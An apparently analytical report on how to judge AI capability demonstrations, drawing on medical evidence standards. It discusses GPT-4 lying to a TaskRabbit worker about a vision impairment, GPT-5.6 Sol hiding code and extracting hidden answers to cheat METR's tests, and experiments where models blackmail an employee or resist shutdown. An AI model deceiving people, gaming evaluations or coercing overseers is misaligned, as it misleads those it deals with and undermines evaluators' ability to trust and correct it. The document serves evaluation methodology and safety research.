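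The ten attempts are a small sample and seven of them failed, but neither fact casts doubt on a success rate above zero. This advice, together with the exception for harms that have no natural baseline, therefore gives the existence claim high certainty. That rating is right for a verified success under one setup at a task that nobody could complete by luck. The complaint that GRADE would rate every AI demonstration as very low certainty is too strong, and applies only to reviewers who stop at the study design.

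### Where the defence fails

The defence treats "can" as an effect, which is a difference from something else. Reviewers can fill in the missing comparison group by assuming a baseline of zero, but they still have to choose what to compare the model with. Compared with a human expert who could finish The Last Ones, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a negative effect, even though it can still complete the attack.

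Zero is also too low a threshold, because even random output has some tiny chance of success. Raising the threshold to 5%, however, can lead reviewers to dismiss rare successes. Suppose a model achieves 2 verified takeovers in 200 attempts, a success rate of 1% with an interval from 0.1% to 3.6%. Following Zeng and colleagues, reviewers would then rate their certainty in "little or no effect". Because the whole interval is below 5%, they would not rate down for imprecision, and they would conclude that the model has little or no effect. But at a 1% success rate, an attacker who could make 200 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one takeover. Reviewers could avoid this by setting a much lower threshold, but only if they anticipated the problem.

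#### The best setup and the average

An existence claim is about the best permitted setup, but GRADE reviewers usually pool studies, which produces an average. An average is useful for drugs, because a panel wants to know what will happen to typical patients. It is less useful for judging what an attacker could do with an AI model, because an attacker who has found a scaffold that works has no reason to use the others.

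Pooling AISI's results with those of the hypothetical second team, which failed 90 times with a plainer scaffold, gives 3 successes in 100 attempts, with an interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. The estimate is now 3%, below the 5% floor. Reviewers choose what to rate based on which side of the threshold the estimate falls on, so they would switch to rating their certainty that the success rate is too low to count, even though AISI's three takeovers still happened.

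GRADE has reviewers present subgroups separately if the difference between them is credible, so they would report the successful scaffold's 3 in 10 apart from the other scaffolds' results. But Guyatt and colleagues want reviewers to name the possible subgroups in advance, ideally no more than three, and to predict which will do better. They discourage searching for subgroups afterwards. Elicitation is largely such a search, since testers try many prompts and tools, keep what works and often can't predict which will work best.

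Their caution is still useful. Suppose testers try 50 setups with ten attempts each, and the true success rate is 5% under all of them. There is about a 44% chance that at least one setup will produce three or more successes, and a report on that setup alone would make the model appear to have cleared the floor. Testers can guard against this by rerunning the best-performing setup and counting only the new attempts. They don't need to average in the other 49 setups.

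Evaluators already publish both existence claims and effect estimates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained hacking challenges at least once, and that it averaged a 59% success rate on another set of tests, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A GRADE reviewer could treat the difference between the two averages as an effect estimate. The "at least once" figure is a count of existence claims, and it depends on the number of attempts. With ten attempts at each of the 22 challenges, a model with a 5% success rate on each would be expected to solve about nine at least once.

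#### Successes and failures have unequal force

In a GRADE assessment, evidence that an effect is above a threshold counts in much the same way as evidence that it is below. Zeng and colleagues give the example of corticosteroids for sepsis, which led to 3 more cases of gastrointestinal bleeding per 1,000 patients (interval from 5 fewer to 13 more) in 17 trials with 4,243 patients. If reviewers consider even 13 more cases trivial and have no other concerns, they can be highly certain that the drugs have little or no effect on bleeding. This certainty is reasonable because another trial would probably use similar drugs in similar patients.

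Suppose that the 90 failures with the plain scaffold had come first. Their interval runs from 0% to 4%, entirely below the floor, so reviewers following the same procedure could be highly certain that the success rate is under 5%. That conclusion is fair for the plain scaffold, but testers build new scaffolds to get different results. If a better one then succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the pooled estimate is 3%, still below the floor. Reviewers who pool the results would lower their certainty by a level or two for inconsistency and imprecision, but would still report that the model probably can't or may not be able to do the task. Yet if the takeovers are verified and the better scaffold is a permitted setup, the claim that no permitted setup works is false, and the reviewers should withdraw it.

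## How does medicine treat single cases that prove a harm?

GRADE places a report of one patient near the bottom of its scale, but some drug safety specialists accept certain single-patient reports as proof. Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that a well-documented case can show beyond reasonable doubt that a drug caused a harm, without confirmation from a trial or a study of many patients. Hauben worked for Pfizer, which would normally benefit more if such reports were doubted than if they were accepted.

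Doctors usually judge a suspected drug reaction by its timing. They ask whether the illness began soon after the patient took the drug, whether it cleared up when the patient stopped, and whether it returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge). In Aronson and Hauben's four types of case, a physical finding ties the harm to the product, so the judgment doesn't depend on timing.

| Type of case | Example | What ties the harm to the product |
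|---|---|---|
| The drug forms a deposit in the body | Kidney stones from the antiviral drug aciclovir | The stone consists of the drug, or of what the body turns it into |
| The injury has a specific site or pattern | Tissue damage where a chemotherapy drug leaks out of a vein | The damage is where the drug escaped |
| A test reproduces the tissue damage or malfunction | Skin reactions to light in people taking some anti-inflammatory drugs | Skin reacts to a patch of the drug under ultraviolet light, but not to a patch without the drug or without the light |
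| The product infects the patient | Sepsis after treatment with BCG, a live bacterium | The organism in the patient is the one in the product |

The kidney stones show how strict the standard is. Triamterene is a diuretic, a drug that makes people pass more urine. If a patient's stone consists mostly or entirely of triamterene, the urine must have contained more of the drug than it could keep dissolved. The stone could not have formed without the drug, so the case counts as proof. A stone with only a trace of triamterene doesn't count, because the patient may already have been forming stones and some of the drug may have settled out with the other material.

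Even a definitive case leaves the size of the risk unknown. Aronson and Hauben say that quantifying it would still require further studies using independent data. A stone made of triamterene would look the same whether the drug caused stones in one user in 100 or one in 100,000. A doctor choosing between diuretics needs to know which rate is right, and researchers can't estimate it without counting both the people who took the drug and those who developed stones.

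### What became of ordinary case reports

Many case reports have no such physical evidence, and researchers seldom follow them up. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, identified 63 suspected reactions, not already known, from all the case reports of drug reactions that five medical journals published in 1997. In 2003 they searched for later studies of these reactions. Nobody had examined 52 of them (83%) in any detail, and controlled studies supported the link in only three. Two British drug reference works had still added 15 and seven of the reactions to their entries, though only one of the added reactions in each work had any confirmation.

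Loke and colleagues concluded that published case reports have limited value as warnings. Aronson, who co-wrote the survey, and Hauben cite it to show that only a minority of anecdotal reports are ever verified. But the 83% is the share of suspicions that nobody tested, not the share that were wrong. Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, replied that these reports are meant to raise suspicions with little effort. In his view, people misuse them when they try to extract proof of a cause or an estimate of risk. He agreed that researchers should follow up more of them.

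Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, checked what had become of 47 anecdotal first reports 18 years after four journals published them in 1963. He judged that 28 had been convincing when they appeared. Some of these described an immediate collapse or an injury where the drug was applied. In others, the reaction returned when the patient was given the drug again, or followed from the drug's known pharmacology. Later evidence confirmed only seven of the other 19.

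This suggests that doctors can often recognise a sound case from its details. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Venning counted the 28 as correct based on those details and did not check them against later studies. He suggested testing his criteria on a larger set of reports.

The 12 suspicions that remained unconfirmed help to explain why so few are ever settled. Eight involved rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, each reported in a single patient. Nobody published another case with the same drug, so these may have been false alarms or real reactions too rare to turn up again. The other four involved common events, such as hair loss in women taking oral contraceptives. Many women lose hair without taking the pill, so more anecdotes would not help. Answering the question would take a large comparison of users and non-users, which is slow. A suspected link between oral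 contraceptives and heart attacks, reported in 1963, was first confirmed seven years later and generally accepted only after 13 years.

Regulators often act before anyone has done such a study. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reviewed withdrawals between 1953 and 2013 and found that case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of them. The share fell to 35% after 2000, although that figure is based on few products. A withdrawal can also prevent confirmation, because nobody takes the drug any more. Venning gives the example of phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant that manufacturers stopped selling after reports of liver damage.

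Follow-up is no better for suspicions that come from statistics. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) found 56 newly suspected reactions to 24 drugs and no later study that confirmed any of them. These suspicions came from searches of report databases for events that came up unusually often with one drug. Researchers can run hundreds of such comparisons quickly, so some will look striking by chance, and the databases don't record how many people took each drug. These signals are a poor guide to how often a carefully documented case correctly identifies a harm.

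### Effects too large to need a trial

Medicine also accepts some benefits without a randomised trial. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary*, give insulin for diabetes and ether for anaesthesia as examples. They compare the effect of a treatment to a signal that has to stand out from noise, where the noise is how the condition would have changed without treatment. A birthmark hardly changes from year to year, so a sudden improvement stands out. Migraines come and go, so a patient who feels better after a pill might have felt better without it.

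One of their cases is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose. Glasziou and colleagues allow ten seconds for this and suppose that the bead had been stuck for two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds. They count half a spontaneous removal over those periods, to avoid dividing by zero, and compare the two rates:

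1 ÷ (0.5 / 720) = 1,440

They warn that this figure is probably too high, because people are more likely to report successes than failures. In the only case series they found, the technique worked in 15 of 19 children, which gives a 95% interval of 54% to 94% for the success rate. So the single case is good evidence that the technique can work, and the series is needed to estimate how often it does.

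A weaker signal can still be convincing. A port-wine stain that has not changed for ten years and then improves within three months of laser treatment gives a ratio of 80. After an operation for severe heartburn, the share of patients with abnormal test results fell from 95% to 5%, a ratio of about 20.

As a rule of thumb, Glasziou and colleagues suggest that an effect is very likely to be real if the ratio is above 10 and the probability of a chance result is below 1%. They draw on simulations in which hidden differences between patients had to be implausibly large to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. Their threshold is stricter than that of GRADE, whose reviewers consider raising the certainty rating by two levels once a ratio passes 5. Smaller ratios are much less reliable evidence of a real effect. Hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene both looked beneficial until trials showed otherwise,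 with misleading ratios of only about 2 (or 0.5, if expressed as a reduction).

A dramatic effect can show that a treatment works for one condition, but not whether it works better than other treatments or for other conditions. The heartburn operation obviously works, but Glasziou and colleagues would still want randomised trials to find out whether it works better than drugs. Early patients given sulphonamides, the first widely used antibacterial drugs, for childbed fever did so much better that the benefit was clear without a trial. In other conditions the benefit was less obvious, and doctors needed controlled trials to tell a moderate effect from none.

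### Identifying a hazard and estimating a risk

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, which is whether something can cause harm, and risk, which is how likely it is to do so. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes expert panels to classify chemicals, infections and other exposures. IARC's *Preamble* (2019), which sets out the panels' procedures, defines a cancer hazard as an agent that is capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. The panels identify hazards and leave risk assessment to others. In 2019 IARC changed the title of its monograph series to match, replacing "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" with "identification of carcinogenic hazards".

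The panels' categories, such as "carcinogenic" and "probably carcinogenic", therefore describe the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer. That evidence can be strong even when the risk is very small at the exposures most people have. IARC still identifies such hazards, partly because exposure levels in many populations are unknown.

IARC seldom accepts a single case as proof of a hazard, even though a hazard claim, like an existence claim, concerns what something can do. Its panels find "sufficient evidence" in humans only when they can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence, which almost always takes more than one study. A single case is hard to attribute to an exposure because people also get cancer without it, and a tumour, unlike a triamterene stone, usually contains nothing that identifies its cause.

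IARC makes exceptions for case series, which can be compelling by themselves when the risk is high and the exposure is unusual, as with plants that contain aristolochic acid. Many early discoveries of workplace cancers also began when workers and their doctors noticed a high number of cases in one trade, but larger studies usually followed before anyone treated the matter as settled.

### Ruling out the rival explanations

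A single case is convincing when no plausible rival explanation remains. *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization* describes a scale from the WHO's drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala that applies a weaker form of this test. If an illness follows a drug within a reasonable time, assessors call the link "probable" when neither disease nor another drug could explain the illness, and "possible" when something else could.

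Coincidence can explain a case more easily than the doctor who reports it may think. Suppose that an illness strikes one person in 100,000 each year and that 1.2 million people take a new drug for one month. About one of them will develop the illness that month even if the drug is harmless, and the case will look persuasive to the doctor because the illness is so rare and came straight after a new drug. Coincidence is much less likely when the exposure is rare too. Venning was convinced by five patients who developed Fanconi syndrome, a rare kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline, because few people have the syndrome and few take a degraded antibiotic.

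A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a case by how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the bead was going to fall out at a random moment in those two hours, the chance of that happening during the mother's ten-second attempt is 1 in 720. If the technique works as often as it did in the series of 19 children, the chance is 79%. The removal is therefore about 570 times more probable if the technique works. A kidney stone with a trace of triamterene is about equally probable whether or not the drug caused it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the case is almost no evidence.

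A case needs no control group when it is certain what would have happened otherwise, as with bleeding after a colonoscopy. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) make the same argument in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* about treatments for patients who would otherwise almost certainly die soon. One of them worked for ZOLL, which makes defibrillators, and the argument favours that kind of device, but the reasoning is sound.

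Rival explanations are hardest to exclude when nobody has thought of them. Some injected drugs come in cartridges with latex parts, and Aronson and Hauben note that a reaction at the injection site may be an allergy to the latex. A doctor who considered only the drug and the needle could document such a case thoroughly and still blame the wrong thing. Aronson and Hauben would attribute the reaction to the whole product, because the evidence doesn't show which part caused it. A demonstration of an AI capability must also exclude rival explanations, such as a leaked answer or help from a tester.

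## When does a demonstration settle the question?

A demonstration settles an existence claim when only the model's own capability could have produced the success. Several well-known AI successes failed this standard or may have failed it. In one, a researcher helped the model. In others, the model cheated, the answer already existed, or another group's unpublished work may have reached the model before it succeeded.

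### Help from a researcher

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4, released with the model in 2023, included a story about a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated software. In the account, which Vice quoted, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get the puzzle solved. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Many people took the story as a sign that GPT-4 would think of hiring and deceiving a person on its own.

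In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), researchers at AISI, object that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. They add that outsiders cannot check for further hints because the transcript is not public, but METR, which ran the test and evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published a redacted transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*.

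The transcript mostly supports the objection. The researchers' prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The prompt also gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit login, a debit card and a fake name. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher followed its written commands and typed back what was on each page.

The worker opened the account, but the model met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to have another copy of itself solve the puzzle. The researcher replaced that line with a note that the hired worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then asked the worker for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and it wrote the lie without help. The worker solved two puzzles, but the second timed out before the model could submit the answer, and the researcher ended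 the run.

METR explains that its researchers could at the time help the model if it got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons, because they wanted to explore capabilities just out of its reach. In a later set of evaluations, people intervened only to get past refusals.

The record supports the narrow existence claim that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to keep a person cooperating, because it wrote the lie itself. The record does not show that GPT-4 could on its own hire someone to get past a CAPTCHA, because a researcher supplied the idea, did the browsing and provided one step of the reasoning, and the login still failed. It is also poor evidence that the model tends to lie unprompted, because the prompt had already given it a false name to use.

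### Cheating on the test

METR often summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

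| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The middle interval is wide because discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

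For an existence claim, a run in which the model read the answer has to be discarded. Scoring it as a failure is a reasonable convention when estimating a success rate, but it can understate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Cheating that METR didn't detect would inflate the estimate.

The cheating is, however, a success at a different task. A record of a model extracting hidden source code is a good demonstration that it can find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment.

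### An answer that already existed

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, also a mathematician. In October 2025, Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5 had found answers to ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, repeated this but called the ten problems "previously unsolved".

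Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found published work that already solved the problems. As The Decoder explains, "open" on Bloom's site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, the model had instead returned references, as a good literature search should. The mistake was Weil's description of the result.

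The list was an unreliable test of original mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom hoped modern techniques could resolve many of the obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones. Some of the obscure ones had already been resolved without his knowing. Erdős had also stated some problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. A model could therefore appear to solve a problem by answering an easier reading of it.

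Checking the proofs would not have exposed this error, because they were correct. Rerunning the model would not have helped either, since it would probably have found the same papers. A model that can search the literature is about equally likely to return a published solution whether or not it could have proved the result itself, so returning one gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that the model can do original mathematics.

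A false success is not evidence that the capability is absent. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in 2026, reports that each month AI agents are now solving several Erdős problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

### A discovery with disputed credit

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding Claude made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system from which scientists developed a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria, and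 Anthropic named the system ART. Its function is unknown, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the preprint.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but that Anthropic credited Claude with apparently being the first to recognise the wider system around it, including the repeats and a second protein.

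Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them.

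Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

Both accounts could be true, since Mestre's team may have recognised the system first and Claude may have found it independently in the same public data. Independent discovery is fairly common in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a Stanford team had separately described a comparable but distinct system. If both accounts are true, Claude can find such systems, even though it was not the first to find this one.

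But if Mestre's drafts did influence the model, the search shows much less. His account describes a specific way this could have happened. Anthropic denies it, but only Anthropic can inspect the relevant records. An outside auditor could check the training data for the drafts, or Anthropic could repeat the search with a model it finished training before Mestre uploaded them. Until someone does one of these, the claim that Claude made the discovery with only high-level direction remains plausible but unverified.

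### How much should one success change a sceptic's mind?

The weight of a success depends on how often the test would report one for a model that lacks the capability (the false-positive rate). It also depends on how likely the claim was before the test. Suppose that a claim has a prior probability of 1% and that a capable model would certainly succeed. If the false-positive rate is 5%, the probability after one success is

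0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

Among 1,000 claims like this one, 10 would be true and all 10 would produce a success. About 50 of the 990 false claims would also produce a success. So about 10 of the 60 successes, or 17%, would come from true claims. If better checks cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, only about one false claim would produce a success, and the probability that a success came from a true claim would rise to about 91%.

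| False-positive rate | After one success, if the prior was 1% | If it was 10% | If it was 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Even a sloppy test is fairly convincing when the claim was already likely, but a surprising claim needs a much cleaner test. METR reasoned in a similar way about GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no robust measurement of its own, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

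A model that has the capability may also fail often. If it succeeds in only 30% of attempts and the test has a 5% false-positive rate, one success raises a 1% prior probability that the model has the capability to only about 6%.

#### When repeating the test helps

With a 5% false-positive rate, two successes in a row would raise the 1% prior to about 80%, and three would raise it to about 99%. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, as lucky guesses are. A leaked answer produces a false success every time, so repetition makes the evidence look stronger without improving it.

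Testers have to change something to catch an error that recurs. Eulig found 7 cases in 28 runs in which an AI agent reached a result that looked right but defended it with wrong physics. Three came from the open-ended search for a way to tell electrons from muons. The agents measured the share of each particle's light that reached the detector early. This measure separated the particles well at 10 metres, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, but at 25 metres it was 0.51 for both.

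The agents had attributed the gap to electrons giving a sharper first burst of light, but muons give the sharper burst. Rerunning the test at 10 metres would have confirmed the mistake each time. Eulig proposes testing the claim under conditions the agent didn't use. That check caught the cases where an agent had generalised too far, and recalculating with a measure already known to work caught the rest. The evidence comes from a single simulated detector, but the check is easy enough to use elsewhere.

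#### When testers report only the successes

Selective reporting can undermine even an existence claim if the test sometimes reports false successes. Suppose that a model can do none of 100 independent tasks and that each test has a 1% false-positive rate. The chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks that no AI has solved, and each task has an independent 1% chance of a false positive. A model that can solve none of them would still appear to solve at least one 63% of the time. A reader who learns only that the model "solved a problem that no AI had solved before" therefore has weak evidence of capability, with a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6. To keep the chance of any false success below 5%, testers would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per task.

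Testers can strengthen the evidence by rerunning each apparent success from scratch. If the errors are due to chance, a model that can do none of the tasks has only about a 1% chance of passing the same task twice. The reader still needs to know that the testers tried 100 tasks.

#### Where the false-positive rate comes from

Testers rarely know their false-positive rate. They could estimate it by running a model that lacks the capability through the same test, but this takes many runs. They would need 59 runs without a false success to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%. AISI paid about $85 for each network attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost about $255,000.

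A weak model may also be too weak to cheat, so its clean record would be little evidence about a stronger one. Testers can often learn more by running the same strong model on a version of the task with no honest solution, such as a simulated network from which they have removed every route in. Any recorded success must then come from cheating or a scoring error.

Confidence in a single demonstration depends mostly on reading the record closely and ruling out each rival explanation. Doctors do much the same when they use a kidney stone made of a drug to prove, from one patient, that the drug can cause harm.

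### Lessons from ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs in a few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently inventing a name for it. Koko, a gorilla, learned more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought they were close to a breakthrough.

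Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, shared the excitement and named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a string of 16 signs asking for an orange, with no grammatical structure. Nim may simply have learned that making many signs brought food sooner. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

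"Water bird" has the same weakness. Washoe may have been naming a new animal, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Nobody had worked out how often such pairs would occur by chance.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research similarly relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language better suited to human intentions. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely, and they acknowledge that not every criticism applies to every paper.

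Summerfield and colleagues' most useful criticism is that some studies lack controls. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to hazardous questions, and when the models did so, the researchers warned that models could hide their abilities in safety tests. Models that simply follow instructions would produce the same result. In a study of chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as "hacks", and an unexpected move may just be a bad one.

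In other experiments, researchers give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems at all costs and to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict on a harmless subject. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might waver in the same way. If it did, the original result would mostly be evidence about how models handle contradictory instructions.

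#### Are anecdotes enough for worst cases?

One objection is that anecdotes are a fair way to measure capability if the concern is the worst case, because a single success would show that a disaster is possible. Summerfield and colleagues reply that anecdotes can highlight a risk but cannot establish a behaviour, since it may be a one-off. They give the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be cheating or an honest mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would show which.

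The tennis example is persuasive about cheating because cheating is a tendency, but it is less persuasive about ability. If a player hits one serve at 200 kilometres an hour and the radar gun is accurate, the player can serve that fast, however many slower serves came before, since nobody does it by accident. Replication is still worthwhile, mainly to check the radar gun.

In a published response, a researcher who worked on four of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticise accepts that claims about propensity need controls, since a model can very easily be instructed to show almost any tendency. For capability, he thinks one demonstration can be enough if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be random, though he concedes that researchers can easily overestimate how sophisticated a behaviour is. He also defends tests that look for any failure, because one counterexample refutes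 the claim that a model always follows its rules. He disagrees most strongly about language, arguing that describing deception without reference to beliefs and goals would make the papers harder to understand for little scientific gain.

Summerfield and colleagues also argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers should judge evidence the same way however alarming the conclusion, in reply to the objection that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weaker evidence. This seems right, and people can still act early, because how strong the evidence is and what to do about it are separate judgements, as in GRADE.

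#### Which claim does the evidence support?

Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model plays an assistant at a fictional company and finds an email revealing an employee's affair. It then uses the affair to blackmail the employee, who stands in the way of its goal. The researchers had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

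If nobody supplied the threat, one such run is enough to show that the model can write a blackmail threat that fits the situation. It also refutes the claim that the model would never write one. It is very weak evidence about how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Estimating that would require measuring how often it does so across many realistic situations, with control conditions that vary the pressure and the available alternatives.

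A capability claim therefore needs a success with no rival explanation, and a propensity claim needs rates and controls.

### A checklist for a verified demonstration

The importance of the items below depends on the task. The transcript matters more than the number of attempts for a long task such as AISI's network takeover, but the number of attempts may matter most for a short puzzle with a guessable answer.

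1. Fix the task, the scoring rule and the permitted setups before the first run. If the claim is about discovery, search for existing solutions and ask specialists about unpublished ones. This would have caught the Erdős error before anyone announced it.
2. Keep the full transcript, including the prompts, the tool outputs and the model's reasoning. If the content is too hazardous to publish, let outside reviewers read it. Journalists who had only the short account of the CAPTCHA test couldn't see that the prompt had told GPT-4 to hire someone.
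3. Declare all human help, and mark every line that a person wrote or changed. METR's transcript does this, which is why readers can tell that the lie was the model's own and the idea of returning to the worker was not.
4. Report the number of attempts. Include the other tasks and setups, the runs that testers discarded and the rule they used to discard them. Show the result under each reasonable way of scoring suspected cheating, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.
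5. Include a control run. Give the same model a version with no honest solution, to expose cheating and scoring errors, or change the details so that a memorised answer no longer fits. If the claim is that the model worked something out, leave out the hint or document that might have supplied the answer.
6. Ask an independent team to reproduce the success from the written description, with its own scoring and the freedom to publish a failure. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol came close, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

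## What does a failed attempt to elicit a capability show?

A verified demonstration can settle an existence claim, but a failed attempt can have causes other than a lack of capability. The model may succeed only some of the time under the tested setup, and the testers may have stopped before it did. Or the setup may have held the model back, so that more attempts would also have failed. Testers can calculate the chance of seeing no successes at any given success rate, but they have no formula for how much a better setup might change the result and have to judge that from experiments.

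### Zero successes in a row

If a model succeeds at rate p under one setup and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that succeeds on 26% of its attempts would fail ten times in a row in about one test out of 20. Ten straight failures are therefore reasonable grounds for doubting any success rate above 26%, but poor grounds for doubting a rate of 10%, at which they would happen 35% of the time.

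Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound on p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Failures, with no success | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% |
| 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, like those given above for AISI's network results, would extend to 31% after ten failures because it leaves only 2.5% at each end.

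The last two rows are the sizes of real tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the security company APIsec, applies the bound to public safety benchmarks, including the 520-prompt AdvBench. Even a modest bound is expensive for a long task. Bringing the upper bound below the 5% floor takes 59 straight failures, and 59 attempts at The Last Ones cost about $5,000 at AISI's price for Claude Opus 4.6.

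The formula also overstates the evidence when attempts resemble each other. Many benchmarks contain families of prompts written from the same template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between them. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide as much evidence as about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but it is certain that the bound should rise.

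This problem is worse for human testers. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt. Kaur warns that counting the messages as a hundred attempts is probably the easiest way to misuse the formula in the tester's favour.

### How much a better setup can change

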